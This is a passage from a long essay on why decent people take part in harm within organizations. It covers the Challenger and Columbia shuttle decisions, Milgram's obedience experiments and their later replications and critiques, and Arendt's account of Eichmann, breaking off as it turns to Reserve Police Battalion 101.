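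A manager who knew these odds and cared only about the schedule would still have waited for a warmer day, and perhaps even until April. The accident grounded the shuttle for 32 months, so an extra 11 percent risk of such a delay amounts to an average loss of about three and a half months. The real managers presumably cared about the crew and launched anyway because they thought the risk was far smaller. This is good evidence for the reply to the objection, since a correct belief about the risk would have stopped the launch under almost any set of values.

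Beliefs about the safety of the shuttle as a whole varied even more. In his appendix to the commission's report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one. Over 25 flights, the chance of at least one loss is 22 percent at the engineers' figure and 1 in 4,000 at the managers'. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles.

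The managers' number came from a verbal description of risk rather than from flight experience. Allinson (1998), in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, explains that NASA's assessors first described risks in words and later converted the words to numbers, so "remote" became 1 in 100,000. Allinson also repeats Feynman's criticism of the claim that the O-rings had a safety factor of three. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through, the bridge doesn't have a safety factor of three, because the designers never meant the beam to crack.

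Feynman wrote that the managers exaggerated the shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy", whether to convince outsiders or themselves. He also acknowledged that they may have "sincerely believed" their estimate, which would mean that they hardly communicated with their own engineers. A wish to impress Congress would be a narrow interest, but managers who had it could still have cared about the crew.

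### What Vaughan expected and what she found

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), contrasts two explanations of the decision. One is the amoral calculator model, in which managers break a rule when they expect the gains to outweigh the likely penalty. In the famous case of the Ford Pinto, officials at Ford compared the cost of a safer design with the deaths it would prevent, valued each life at $200,000, and went ahead with the dangerous car. NASA seemed to fit the model too. Congress had underfunded the shuttle, which needed income from launching commercial satellites, and managers appeared to have ignored their engineers and hidden the danger from their superiors to keep to the schedule.

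Vaughan had been looking for a case of misconduct and expected the launch decision to be one. She changed her mind after studying sources that included an archive of more than 200,000 NASA and contractor documents. She concluded that the managers had followed NASA's rules and made a mistake without meaning to harm anyone. She called what she found the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to treat a repeated warning sign as acceptable.

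Each time a booster came back with damage nobody had predicted, the engineers and managers responsible for it treated the damage as an increased risk. They ran tests and calculations until they could explain it and show that the joint still had a margin of safety. They then declared the risk acceptable and recommended the next flight, and the damage they had accepted became part of the standard for judging later flights. In 1984, for example, they calculated that a ring could never lose more than 0.090 inch to erosion. A year later a ring lost almost twice that much, but they explained this too, and the shuttle kept flying.

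Each decision looked reasonable by itself. Most flights came back without booster damage, and when damage occurred, it seemed to have a local cause that engineers could fix. Vaughan thinks a sudden change, or the same damage on every flight, would have alarmed the engineers much more.

In her account, production pressure affected which options people took seriously, but rarely led them to consciously risk lives for the schedule. They were uneasy about the rings, but a long halt for more tests would have been very expensive, so they kept flying while they worked on the problem. On the night of the teleconference, Thiokol's engineers hurried to finish before midnight, when costly launch preparations would begin. They divided the charts among themselves and sent them without checking them together. NASA's managers found errors in the charts and attacked the argument more harshly than usual.

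Vaughan's other main cause is structural secrecy, the way a large organization's ordinary structure hides information without anyone trying to. The shuttle had 60 million parts, so senior officials had to rely on summaries from the people who worked on them. After the cold flight of January 1985, Thiokol's analysis filled 18 pages and mentioned temperature. By the time it reached headquarters, it had been reduced to a single chart that left temperature out. According to Vaughan, all but one of Thiokol's engineers left the teleconference expecting more damage to the boosters but not a catastrophe. The one who feared a catastrophe had said nothing during the call, out of respect for NASA's customs about who should speak.

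Vaughan's claim that nobody broke a rule is open to dispute. The Rogers Commission found that NASA required managers to report launch constraints to the next level up, and that Marshall hadn't done so. Aldrich testified that critical problems should have come to him. But Mulloy considered the O-ring question settled at his own level, and Vaughan thinks the commission misunderstood how NASA's procedures worked. The commission also concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their recommendation "to accommodate a major customer". If the commission is right, the company's own interest influenced the decision more, and more consciously, than Vaughan allows. But there is no sign that any of the managers expected the crew to die.

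### Who was responsible

Allinson, a philosopher, thinks Vaughan turns responsible people into cogs. He quotes her conclusion that, given the cultures to which the participants belonged, they were unlikely to have decided otherwise. By that reasoning, he says, the court at Nuremberg should have condemned no one. The two engineers who knew most about the joint, presumably Boisjoly and Thompson, saw the danger and said so. McDonald, who was in Florida, also argued against the launch, which strengthens the objection to Vaughan. Allinson believes that managers who want to do something that could kill people must show that it is safe, and that obeying a reporting rule is no excuse for keeping quiet in an emergency.

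He also blames earlier choices. NASA picked Thiokol because it was cheap, although its proposal had ranked last of four on design. Senior officials later cut the budget for safety staff. Nobody told the crew about the O-rings, so the people with the strongest reason to stop the launch had no chance to object. Even John Young, the head of the astronaut office, wrote after the accident that no one he knew had been aware of the seal.

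Allinson's claim that nearly 20 engineers voted unanimously against the launch is overstated. About ten took part in the private discussion, and Boisjoly testified that nobody had polled him.

Vaughan's 1998 article contains the best available answer to Allinson, though it wasn't written as one. It shows that an explanation of why people chose badly does not have to excuse them. She writes that people "must be held responsible" for the harm they do and that punishment is appropriate but insufficient, because whoever takes over the job will face the same goals, budgets and habits. She would also hold top administrators to account for setting goals that their organization lacks the resources to meet.

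The dissenters' history supports her account. Boisjoly told the commission that he had been comfortable with flying as long as the temperature stayed within past experience. McDonald had signed the December letter asking NASA to close the O-ring problem. Hardy and Mulloy recalled that, just before Thiokol's managers went off the line, he also urged them to remember that the secondary ring was in position to seal. Hardy took this as support for launching. These men had accepted the O-ring damage along with everyone else, and they resisted only when faced with a forecast of extreme cold.

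But Allinson is right that the launch was not inevitable. Thiokol first recommended against launching, and Hardy had said he wouldn't overrule that recommendation. Lund's own engineers had told him what was at stake, and if he had stuck to his recommendation for another half-hour, Challenger would probably not have launched the next morning.

Concern for the crew led some people to speak up, but not to go around their superiors. Boisjoly stopped because he believed that managers had the right to decide once they had heard the engineers, an attitude to authority that Milgram's experiments would help to explain. Ebeling didn't confront the managers that night, and ten years later he said he should have done more, according to the Online Ethics Center. A man who cared only about his career could have made McDonald's remark about a board of inquiry, because it appealed to the fear of blame, which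 in this case was a reason to choose safety.

### Columbia and the limits of correction

NASA redesigned the joint that had failed, adding a third O-ring and heaters to keep it warm, and the joint never destroyed another shuttle. The agency also tried to find other weak points before they caused an accident. An outside committee reviewed NASA's new method for ranking critical parts. Its report, published by the National Academies, called the method a significant step forward but raised some concerns and recommended simplifying it.

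People at NASA even worried about the right part of the shuttle. In 1988 the head of its mission-safety office and some astronauts told a visiting risk analyst they were worried about the tiles that protected the shuttle from heat on its return to Earth, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

When the shuttle Columbia launched in January 2003, a piece of foam insulation broke off the fuel tank and damaged the heat shield on the shuttle's left wing. The damage caused the shuttle to break up on its way home, killing another crew of seven. Foam had come off on many earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while Columbia was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them.

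The foam that damaged Columbia in 2003 had nothing to do with the O-rings, so the 1986 repair had worked. But like the American nuclear forces, NASA had fixed the fault much more thoroughly than the habits that had let it grow. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 2015), an enlarged edition of a 1996 book, connects the Columbia accident to a decision process similar to the one that preceded Challenger. In the seventeen years between the accidents, 87 successful flights had given people at NASA new reasons to trust what they were doing.

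Vaughan took part in the Columbia investigation and looked back on it for the fortieth anniversary of Challenger in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. After the investigators published their report, she went to a NASA luncheon in Washington, nervous because not everyone at the agency had liked her book. People thanked her and asked her to sign copies, and one woman burst into tears and said, "I can't believe we did this again."

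## Milgram's obedience experiments

Roger Boisjoly stopped arguing against the Challenger launch because he believed his managers had the right to decide. About 25 years earlier, Stanley Milgram, a 27-year-old psychologist at Yale, began measuring how much harm people will do to a stranger when they think someone else has that right. He wanted to know how so many people could have taken part in the Holocaust. His volunteers had no budget to defend or enemy to fear, so his experiments separate the effect of authority from other pressures better than any historical case can.

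### The shock machine

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes the first version. Milgram recruited 40 men from around New Haven, including postal clerks, teachers, engineers and laborers, for what he told them was a study of memory. Each man got $4.50 for turning up and could keep it whatever happened. At the laboratory, each man met a mild-mannered accountant who posed as another volunteer but worked for Milgram. A rigged draw made the real volunteer the "teacher" and the accountant the "learner". An experimenter in a gray coat then strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and attached an electrode to his wrist.

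The teacher tested the learner on pairs of words. For every wrong answer, the teacher had to press a switch on a shock generator, moving one switch higher each time. The 30 switches went up in 15-volt steps, from 15 volts ("Slight Shock") past "Danger: Severe Shock" to 450 volts, labeled only "XXX". The learner received no shocks, but each teacher got a real 45-volt shock beforehand as a sample. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall, and after 315 volts he fell silent. When a teacher hesitated, the experimenter used up to four prods. He asked the teacher to continue, then said that the experiment required it, then that it was absolutely essential, and finally that the teacher had no other choice. If the teacher still refused, the session ended.

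Twenty-six of the 40 men went to 450 volts. Fourteen Yale psychology students had predicted, on average, that about one person in a hundred would. Milgram also asked psychiatrists about a version in which the learner shouts, demands to be let out at 150 volts and later screams. He recounts in *The Perils of Obedience* that the psychiatrists expected most people to stop by 150 volts, 4 percent to reach 300, and about one in a thousand to reach the end. In that version, 25 of 40 participants reached the end.

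Few participants obeyed calmly. Men sweated, trembled, stuttered and dug their fingernails into their skin, and 14 of the first 40 had fits of nervous laughter. One businessman pushed his fist into his forehead and muttered that he wanted to stop, but he obeyed to the end. Milgram concluded that many participants were acting against their own values.

Milgram had good evidence that his participants held those values. In another version, 40 people could choose the level of every shock themselves. They averaged less than 60 volts, 38 of them never went past 150, and only one went to 450. Nobody in either version faced a punishment or stood to gain anything. An instruction from a man with no power over them was enough to raise the number who went to 450 volts from one in 40 to 25 in 40, which strongly supports the view that decent values aren't enough.

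The same numbers also partly support the objection. Someone who didn't care about the learner would have had little reason to stop, and 15 of the 40 did stop. Fear of blame may explain a few of these refusals. A medical technician Milgram calls Gretchen Brandt quit at 210 volts, saying she didn't want to be responsible if anything happened to the man. She may have acted out of conscience or caution, but most of the people who quit talked about the learner's suffering.

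### When people refused

Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment between August 1961 and May 1962, with 780 participants. The counts below come from *Meta-Milgram* (2014), in which Haslam, Loughnan and Perry checked the results against his handwritten data sheets.

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Baseline: learner in the next room, protests audible | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
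| Participant holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Experimenter leaves and gives orders by telephone | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Two experimenters disagree about continuing | 4 of 20 (20%); none, according to Milgram |
| Two fellow teachers refuse | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Participant reads the questions, another person gives the shocks | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |

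With groups of only 40 people, chance can easily move the result by 15 percentage points in either direction. When Milgram ran one version twice with different actors, 26 people obeyed the first time and 20 the second. So the drop from 25 to 16 when the learner was in the room might be partly due to chance, but the drop from 25 to 4 when other teachers refused is too large to be explained by chance.

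Sympathy for the learner had more effect the closer he was to the participant, both physically and personally. The planners of SIOP-62 were at the other extreme, since they would never meet anyone in the target cities.

The telephone version suggests that much of the obedience came from embarrassment. Participants found it very hard to tell a polite man to his face that he was doing wrong. Milgram noticed that some were even reluctant to hurt the experimenter's feelings. In his 1974 book he reports that several people assured the experimenter over the phone that they were raising the voltage while they kept pressing the lowest switch. They already cared about the learner, and over the phone they could act on that concern without a confrontation.

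Participants also tended to stop when the experimenters disagreed. Milgram wrote that when one experimenter said to stop and the other said to go on, nobody gave a shock past that point. Nick Haslam and his colleagues count four people who continued to 450 volts in a second part of the session, but even by their count most participants quit. NASA's managers had not heard a similar disagreement at Thiokol because the company had muted its telephone line.

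When two other teachers openly refused to continue, 36 of 40 participants refused as well. Pressure to obey had little effect, with 29 of 40 obeying when two other teachers urged them on, compared with 25 at baseline. But a refusal may need to be dramatic to influence others. *Alive and well after all these years* (Burger, 2011) reports no significant difference when a single actor quietly dropped out at 90 volts. Like Burger's actor, General Shoup dissented alone at Omaha, although his protest was not quiet.

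The most worrying result for large organizations is that 37 of the assistants carried on, because most jobs in such organizations are like theirs. They excused themselves by saying the responsibility belonged to the man at the switch. Milgram thought this arrangement was "dangerously typical" of a complex society, because so many people are only an intermediate link in a chain of actions.

Deference could also protect the learner. In one version, the experimenter told the participant to stop and the learner insisted on continuing. All 20 participants stopped. This fits the high reliability theorists' belief that it matters a great deal whether leaders put safety first, since people in the habit of following leaders will follow them whether their orders cause harm or prevent it.

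People also tended to stop when they learned something new and to carry on when the next step was just 15 volts more. In the first version, nobody stopped before 300 volts, and nine of the 14 who refused did so at 300 or 315, the two levels at which the learner pounded on the wall. When participants could hear him shouting, the most common stopping point was 150 volts, where he first demanded to be released. Burger guesses that few, if any, would have pressed the 450-volt switch if Milgram had asked them to start there. The normalization of deviance at NASA had also happened in small steps, until the forecast of extreme cold gave Boisjoly something new to react to.

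Across the 21 versions in which obeying meant going to 450 volts, 323 of 740 people (43.6 percent) obeyed, so most refused. But the pooled rate isn't an estimate of how obedient people are, because it depends on which versions Milgram ran. He could have raised or lowered it by running more sessions with assistants or with rebellious peers.

### Repeating the experiment

Ethics committees would not allow a full repetition today, so in a study published in 2009, Jerry Burger, a psychologist at Santa Clara University, stopped each session just after the learner's protest at 150 volts. In Milgram's comparable version, 33 of 40 people had continued past that point, and 26 of those 33, or 79 percent, had gone on to the maximum of 450 volts. *Obedience to Authority*, a textbook chapter by Uzelac and Yang, reports that 70 percent of Burger's participants were willing to continue, compared with 82.5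 percent of Milgram's. The difference was not statistically significant. If 79 percent of those willing to continue had also gone on to the end, about 55 percent of Burger's whole group would have reached 450 volts. Burger had screened out vulnerable people and told everyone several times that they could leave and keep the money, which may have made refusal easier.

Dariusz Doliński and colleagues followed Burger's design in Poland and found even more compliance. In their study, published in 2017, 90 percent of participants complied fully, but they had pressed only the switches up to 150 volts, so the figure is not comparable with Milgram's 65 percent. Participants withdrew three times as often when the learner was a woman, but too few withdrew to tell whether this was more than chance. A French television producer staged a fuller version of the experiment as a game show, in which 80 percent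 of contestants gave the maximum shock, according to Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Milgram Experiment in Authoritarian Times*.

The task and setting were unfamiliar to all these participants. Two studies of obedience among hospital nurses doing their own jobs had almost opposite results.

In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues had a stranger posing as a doctor telephone 22 nurses on duty and order them to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. The label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams, and hospital rules forbade nurses to take such an order by phone from someone they did not know. Twenty-one of the 22 set out to give the drug, which was made up and harmless, before an observer stopped them. When the researchers described the situation to 12 other nurses, ten said they would not have given the drug.

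Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson ran a similar experiment in 1977 with Valium, a drug the nurses knew well, at about three times the usual dose. The caller gave the name of a real doctor at the hospital, and the nurses were free to talk to one another. Only two of 18 were ready to give the drug. These nurses could recognize the danger and check their doubts with a colleague, and there is no reason to think they cared more about their patients than the nurses in the study eleven years earlier. The researchers changed several things at once, so it is unclear which mattered most, but knowing the drug and being able to talk to colleagues clearly made it much easier for the nurses to act on their values.

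### Predicted and actual whistle-blowing

Refusing to do harm protects nobody if the organization can find someone else to do it. Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange therefore gave people a chance to report wrongdoing as well as to refuse. In their study, published in 2012, an experimenter at a university in Amsterdam told 149 students that he planned to test the effects of sensory deprivation. He said that earlier volunteers had panicked and hallucinated, and that some had begged him in vain to stop. He asked each student to write an enthusiastic statement that would persuade friends to take part, without mentioning the risks. He then left the room, where a student who thought the study unethical could report it by putting a form from the university's research committee in a mailbox.

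The researchers also described the situation to 138 other students and asked what they would do.

| Response | Predicted for themselves | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the statement | 3.6% | 76.5% |
| Refused | 31.9% | 14.1% |
| Reported the study | 64.5% | 9.4% |

The students expected a little more obedience from others than from themselves, but still predicted that only about 19 percent of typical students at their university would obey. Most of those who reported the study had written the statement first, so even they avoided open defiance. The students risked very little by reporting, while employees who report their employer usually risk much more.

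The gap between prediction and behavior matters for anyone who relies on an organization's members to step in. The 138 students probably answered sincerely. They based their predictions on their values, which were sound, but didn't account for how awkward the situation would be. The psychiatrists made the same mistake about Milgram's volunteers, and the ten nurses may have made it about themselves.

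### Did they stop feeling responsible?

Milgram thought that people under orders enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes and no longer feel responsible for what they do. In his view, they still have a conscience, but it concerns how well they carry out the task. One of his examples is a welder he calls Bruno Batta, who forced the screaming learner's hand onto the shock plate with a blank face. Afterwards Batta told the experimenter he was honored to have helped and apologized that it "couldn't have been a full experiment".

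Participants did think about responsibility. An unemployed man whom Milgram calls Fred Prozi asked twice who would take responsibility if the learner came to harm. The experimenter said that he would, and Prozi went on to 450 volts, although he thought the learner might be dead. In Burger's replication, 66.7 percent of those who stopped early made a remark suggesting that they felt responsible for the learner, compared with 12.2 percent of those who continued. This doesn't prove that feeling responsible made people stop, since someone who is about to quit has more reason to make such a remark.

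Recent experiments with real shocks support part of Milgram's idea. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (Caspar, 2021) reports that people feel less responsibility, less guilt and less empathy for the victim's pain when they hurt someone on orders than when they freely choose to.

The rest of the theory has not held up well. It says that obedient people enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes. That doesn't explain why participants trembled, argued and tried to help the learner. In a virtual-reality version that Uzelac and Yang describe, participants stressed the correct answers as they read them out, to help the learner choose them. The theory also doesn't explain why obedience ranged from almost nobody to almost everybody across versions of the experiment. Burger writes that few serious researchers talk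 about an agentic state these days.

### Did they believe in the cause?

Alexander Haslam (not the Nick Haslam of *Meta-Milgram*) and Stephen Reicher argue in *Contesting the "Nature" of Conformity* (2012) that people do harm under an authority because they identify with its cause and come to see the harm as serving it. They call this theory engaged followership. In Milgram's laboratory, the cause was science. If they are right, the participants had two decent values that conflicted, and the experimenter persuaded them to act on the wrong one.

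Of the experimenter's four prods, only "You have no other choice" was an outright order. *Shock Treatment* (Haslam, Reicher and Millard, 2015) points out that people nearly always refused when they heard it. Appeals to the needs of the experiment worked better. The order always came after the other three prods, so it may have failed because only the most determined participants heard it. But it was also the least effective prod when researchers gave each one to a separate group in a milder task.

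*Working Toward the Experimenter* (Reicher, Haslam and Smith, 2012) found that obedience was higher in the versions of Milgram's experiment where participants seemed more likely to identify with the experimenter, and lower where they seemed more likely to identify with the learner. Milgram had never measured identification, so the researchers asked psychologists and students to estimate it from descriptions of the versions. Raters who already knew Milgram's results could have based their estimates partly on them. *Shock Treatment* restaged five versions with actors who did not know what the study was about and found similar results, but it had only 14 participants.

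Milgram's own recordings are a problem for Haslam and Reicher's theory. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz listened to 91 interviews that the experimenter held immediately after the sessions, 46 with people who obeyed to the end and 45 with people who refused. Jarrett (2017) summarizes their findings in *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the "obedience experiments" were not really dangerous*. Fewer than a quarter of the obedient participants mentioned the importance of the experiment, while just under 60 percent said they had been following instructions. Only six of all 91 people used the word "science" or "scientific". Haslam and Reicher had relied partly on a questionnaire in which many participants said they were glad to have helped, but participants filled it in long after the session, after Milgram had told them the experiment's real purpose and thanked them.

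Haslam and Reicher replied that the interviews might still be consistent with their theory. That is possible, since people can be loyal to a project without saying so. *Multiple compliant processes* (Hollander and Turowetz, 2018) accepts engaged followership as one explanation among several.

Two works from 2026 have added to the doubts. David Kaposi and David Sumeghy analyzed recordings of 136 sessions to see whether obedient participants had carried out the memory test, as reported in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026). For each shock, the teacher was supposed to read the question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch and read out the correct answer. No obedient participant did this properly throughout. They skipped or spoiled a step in 48.4 percent of the shock sequences, compared with 30.6 percent for the people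 who later refused. The most common violation was reading the next question while the learner was screaming, so that he couldn't have heard it.

Participants devoted to the science of memory would presumably have taken more care. But mistakes became much more common as the learner's protests grew louder, and participants who refused left before the protests were loudest, which may explain some of the difference in mistakes between them and those who obeyed. Stress could also have caused the mistakes, and the tapes can't show what anyone was thinking. *The effect of experimenter identification on (dis)obedience and its mechanisms* (Le and Caspar, 2026) notes that researchers have not always reproduced the link between identification and obedience.

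Attempts to vary the cause participants think they are serving have also had mixed results. Megan Birney, working with Haslam and Reicher, asked people online to attach insulting words to social groups. In one experiment, postgraduates continued for longer when they thought they were helping neuroscience rather than social science. Dolan (2024) reports in *New psychology research adds another twist to Stanley Milgram's famous obedience findings* that the effect was weaker in the general public and absent in a third experiment.

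### Did they think the shocks were real?

The most damaging criticism is that many participants never believed they were hurting anyone. If so, we can learn little from their behavior about what they would do to a real victim. The psychologist Gina Perry argued this in a 2012 book based on Milgram's archive at Yale, and *Milgram Revisited* (Smeulers, 2020) reviews her evidence. When Milgram asked participants afterwards, 56.1 percent said they had fully believed the shocks were real, 24 percent had some doubts but thought they probably were, and 2.4 percent were certain they weren't. In an analysis Milgram did not publish, his assistant Taketo Murata found that the people who fully believed had given weaker shocks. Perry estimates that only about a third of them obeyed to the end.

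Milgram replied at the bottom of Murata's analysis that people who had given strong shocks would naturally claim later to have seen through the trick. He had a point, because the men's sweating and trembling are hard to explain if they thought the shocks were fake. In the 1963 study, they also rated the last shocks at an average of 13.4 on a pain scale that ended at 14. Milgram let many participants leave without telling them the truth, and one of them checked the newspaper's death notices for two weeks.

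In the interviews, 72 percent of the obedient participants said at some point that the learner had not really been harmed. Participants could say this without doubting the whole setup. One man said that if it had been serious, the experimenter would have stopped him. He may well have thought the shocks were real but trusted the experimenter not to let anything terrible happen. This kind of mistaken trust is common, and organizations encourage it because everyone in them has to assume that other people are doing their jobs.

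Caspar's experiments avoid the problem because the shocks are real and the participants know it. Of about 800 volunteers she had tested by 2021, only 27 (3.3 percent) disobeyed her, 21 of them for the victim's sake. An ethics committee would never let her use shocks that seemed nearly as dangerous as Milgram's 450 volts, so her results show that people readily cause pain on request, but not that they would risk killing someone.

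Smeulers concludes that about half of people would follow the experimenter, even leaving out those who seriously doubted that the shocks were real. Perry's figure of a third may be more accurate for people who had no doubts. Either number is hundreds of times what the psychiatrists expected. But if Perry is right, most people who were sure they were hurting someone had values that led them to refuse to go on.

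The tapes also show that the experimenter often went beyond his four prods, especially in later versions of the experiment, and pressed one woman to continue 26 times. So some of what Milgram called obedience looks more like giving in to bullying.

### From one session to a career

Milgram's participants spent about an hour with a stranger they never had to see again, whereas a missile officer or a rocket engineer may spend twenty years among the same people, with a salary, a pension and friendships that depend on getting along with them. Milgram expected a general to command much more obedience than his experimenter did, since the experimenter could not punish or reward anyone. Organizations also choose their staff, and a person who would refuse to aim missiles at cities is unlikely to apply for the job or to last long in it.

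Other differences make refusal easier at work. Burger stresses that Milgram's participants had no idea what was normal in their situation, had to act quickly and had nobody to consult. An experienced employee knows the rules, can ask a colleague and can take time to decide. The nurses who refused the Valium had these advantages. The planners who wrote SIOP-62 also had them, for several months, and still produced the plan, so time to reflect isn't enough when the victims are far away and every colleague is doing the same work.

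*Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of social psychology's classic experiments, argues that Milgram and others were selective in assembling the often-repeated story that nearly anyone will do nearly anything on command. The variations of Milgram's experiment support this criticism, since refusal was common and in some settings almost everyone refused. The variations are more useful as a guide to which settings let people act on their values than as evidence for that story about human nature.

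How well a refusal protects people also depends on whether the organization needs everyone to comply or just one person. In the laboratory, one person's refusal ended the shocks. Suppose each person in an organization would comply with a harmful order 65 percent of the time, independently of the others. If three people must carry out the order together, it will succeed only 27 percent of the time. If one person is enough and the organization can ask up to three, it will succeed 96 percent of the time. People don't actually decide independently, and an open refusal can spread, as it did among Milgram's teachers. But McDonald couldn't stop the Challenger launch by objecting, because Thiokol's managers could approve it without him.

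## Eichmann, Police Battalion 101 and the Danish rescue

In the Holocaust, which Milgram had hoped to explain, Nazi Germany and its helpers murdered about six million Jews. Nobody in charge wanted a disaster during the nuclear false alarms or the Challenger launch, but Germany's leaders wanted this one, so the most basic protection had failed at the top of the state. But Hitler needed many thousands of officials, policemen and soldiers to carry out the killing, and they could still have refused. Historians and philosophers have argued for more than sixty years about why so few did.

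### What Arendt meant by banality

Adolf Eichmann ran the office that organized the deportation of Jews to the death camps. Israeli agents kidnapped him in Argentina in 1960, a court in Jerusalem tried him in 1961, and Israel hanged him in 1962. The philosopher Hannah Arendt, a German Jew who had fled the Nazis, reported on the trial for *The New Yorker*. Her *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963) introduced the phrase "the banality of evil" to describe what she saw there.

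Hannah Arendt thought Eichmann was unable to see anything from another person's point of view, which she called thoughtlessness. He spent months explaining to the German Jew interrogating him why it wasn't his fault that he had never risen above lieutenant colonel. He also insisted that he and the Jewish leaders of Vienna, whose community he was robbing and driving abroad, had been "pulling together". Arendt did not think he was a sadist or stupid, and she could find no motive in him apart from a great eagerness for promotion. In a radio conversation with the historian Joachim Fest, *Hannah Arendt im Gespräch mit Joachim Fest* (1964), she said that Eichmann had no criminal motives in the usual sense and had wanted to go along with the others.

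Arendt used the word "banality" to describe Eichmann, not the crime, which she thought was unprecedented. The philosopher David Luban notes in *Arendt After Jerusalem* that she didn't define "the banality of evil" until 1971, when she applied it to evil on a gigantic scale that can't be traced to the perpetrator's wickedness, mental illness or ideological conviction. She never applied it to every Nazi, and thought some Auschwitz guards were sadists, for example.

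Arendt had no patience with people who went looking for an "Eichmann in every one of us", although in the popular version of her argument, anyone in his place would have done the same. That view is closer to that of Milgram, who, as Smeulers recounts, concluded from his experiments that probably anyone could become a perpetrator. The confusion is understandable, because Arendt did write that the trouble with Eichmann was that so many people were like him and that they were "terrifyingly normal". But she compared a functionary who says that somebody else would have done his job to a criminal who points to the crime statistics and says that somebody had to commit the day's crimes. In the verdict she wanted the judges to give, they tell Eichmann that he would still be guilty if 80 million Germans had done as he did.

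She developed the point in *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, a 1964 essay that The Montréal Review reprinted in 2023. She argued that children obey, but an adult who "obeys" a government is supporting it. If a defendant says he was only a cog, the court should, in her view, ask why he became one and why he remained one.

In the essay, Arendt also challenges the idea that people's values are a stable protection. She had watched German society adapt to Hitler in 1933, and she thought respectable people had changed their values about as easily as they might have changed their table manners. In her account, people who prided themselves on firm moral standards gave way first, because they were attached to having standards but didn't much mind which ones. Those who refused to take part tended to be doubters, who asked whether they could live with themselves as murderers.

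Arendt based this on experience and offered no count of who refused. Some rescuers, such as the French Protestants who hid Jewish refugees in Le Chambon-sur-Lignon, certainly acted on firm beliefs they had held for years. But if she is even partly right, a survey of German morals in 1930 would have been a poor guide to what Germans did in 1942.

Some ordinary scruples survived the change but protected no one. Arendt observed that cruelty troubled Eichmann's conscience but murder did not. He directed officials to avoid "unnecessary hardships" during deportations, and when a policeman suggested that this was an odd thing to say about people on their way to be killed, Eichmann didn't understand what he meant.

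### What Eichmann said in Argentina

Arendt's portrait of Eichmann has not held up well. In 1957 he talked at length to Willem Sassen, a Dutch Nazi journalist, and a circle of other Nazis in Buenos Aires who hoped to bring National Socialism back to power. His memoirs and the interview transcripts run to more than 1,300 pages, according to the Hannah Arendt Center's *Excerpts from the Sassen Papers* (2013). The German philosopher Bettina Stangneth pieced them together from several archives for her book *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (German edition 2011, English 2014).

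Among friends, Eichmann sounded like a man with convictions. Roger Berkowitz's review of Stangneth's book in The American Interest (2014) quotes Eichmann as saying that he had been a "cautious bureaucrat" but that a "fanatical warrior" had accompanied him. He had no regrets, and said he would be satisfied if the Germans had killed all 10.3 million Jews in a wartime statistician's count. He blamed himself in part for the failure to kill them all.

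Eichmann's conduct during the war supports this. In *Questioning authority*, Haslam, Reicher and Birney cite historical research showing that Eichmann challenged his superior, Heinrich Himmler, when Himmler wavered over deporting the Jews of Hungary in 1944. Arendt knew that Eichmann had resisted Himmler's later orders to stop the deportations, but she gave a different explanation, which also fits his conduct. She argued that because Hitler's will was law in Germany, a law-abiding Nazi would see the order to stop killing as unlawful.

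What Eichmann said in 1957, when he had no Führer to obey and no career to advance, is harder to explain away. He did have an audience of Nazis to impress, and Arendt and Stangneth agree that he was a braggart and a liar. But in Jerusalem he was on trial for his life, which gave him a much stronger reason to play a part. Nearly every reporter at the trial fell for it, as Stangneth points out in Beckerman's interview with her, *Taking the Banality Out of Evil*, and one called him a "pathetic weakling".

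The historian Richard Wolin is less forgiving. In *The Banality of Evil*, published in the Jewish Review of Books, he says that Arendt had made up her mind about Eichmann before she ever saw him, citing a letter of December 1960 in which she wrote of his "bizarre vacuousness". Luban replies that she was probably reacting to long extracts from the Sassen interviews, which *Life* magazine had published a few days before the letter. If so, she did not prejudge the case without evidence, but her mistake is harder to excuse, because Berkowitz says the extracts included much of the most damning material.

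Berkowitz defends Arendt by arguing that a man can be both an ideologue and thoughtless. Eichmann believed in a war between races and followed that idea wherever it led, so he never had to consider how anything looked to the people he was deporting. The Hannah Arendt Center's *The Eichmann Tapes Are Discovered Again* (2022) adds that the Nazis happened to be the group that offered him an ideology. This may well describe Eichmann accurately, but it gives up part of Arendt's claim, because her 1971 definition excluded ideological conviction.

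A more modest defense of Arendt is that her concept of the banality of evil can hold even if Eichmann was a bad example of it. Berkowitz says that most historians share the view of Christopher Browning, who wrote that Arendt had grasped "an important concept but not the right example". Stangneth considers the concept indispensable. In her view, Eichmann helped design the murder machine, pretended after the war to have been a cog in it, and had understood very well how to use people who wanted only a quiet life and a career. Arendt's description may fit some of those people better than it fits Eichmann.

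### Trapp's offer at Józefów

Reserve Police Battalion 101 offers better evidence about ordinary people, because nobody had picked its men for their zeal. It had about 500 members, mostly from Hamburg, one of the least Nazified cities in Germany. Browning (1991), in *One Day in Jozefow*, reconstructed what they did from interrogations of 210 former members in the 1960s and early 1970s. The rank and file were 39 years old on average and had grown up before Hitler came to power. Most were workers, such as dockers and truck drivers, and about a quarter belonged to the Nazi Party.

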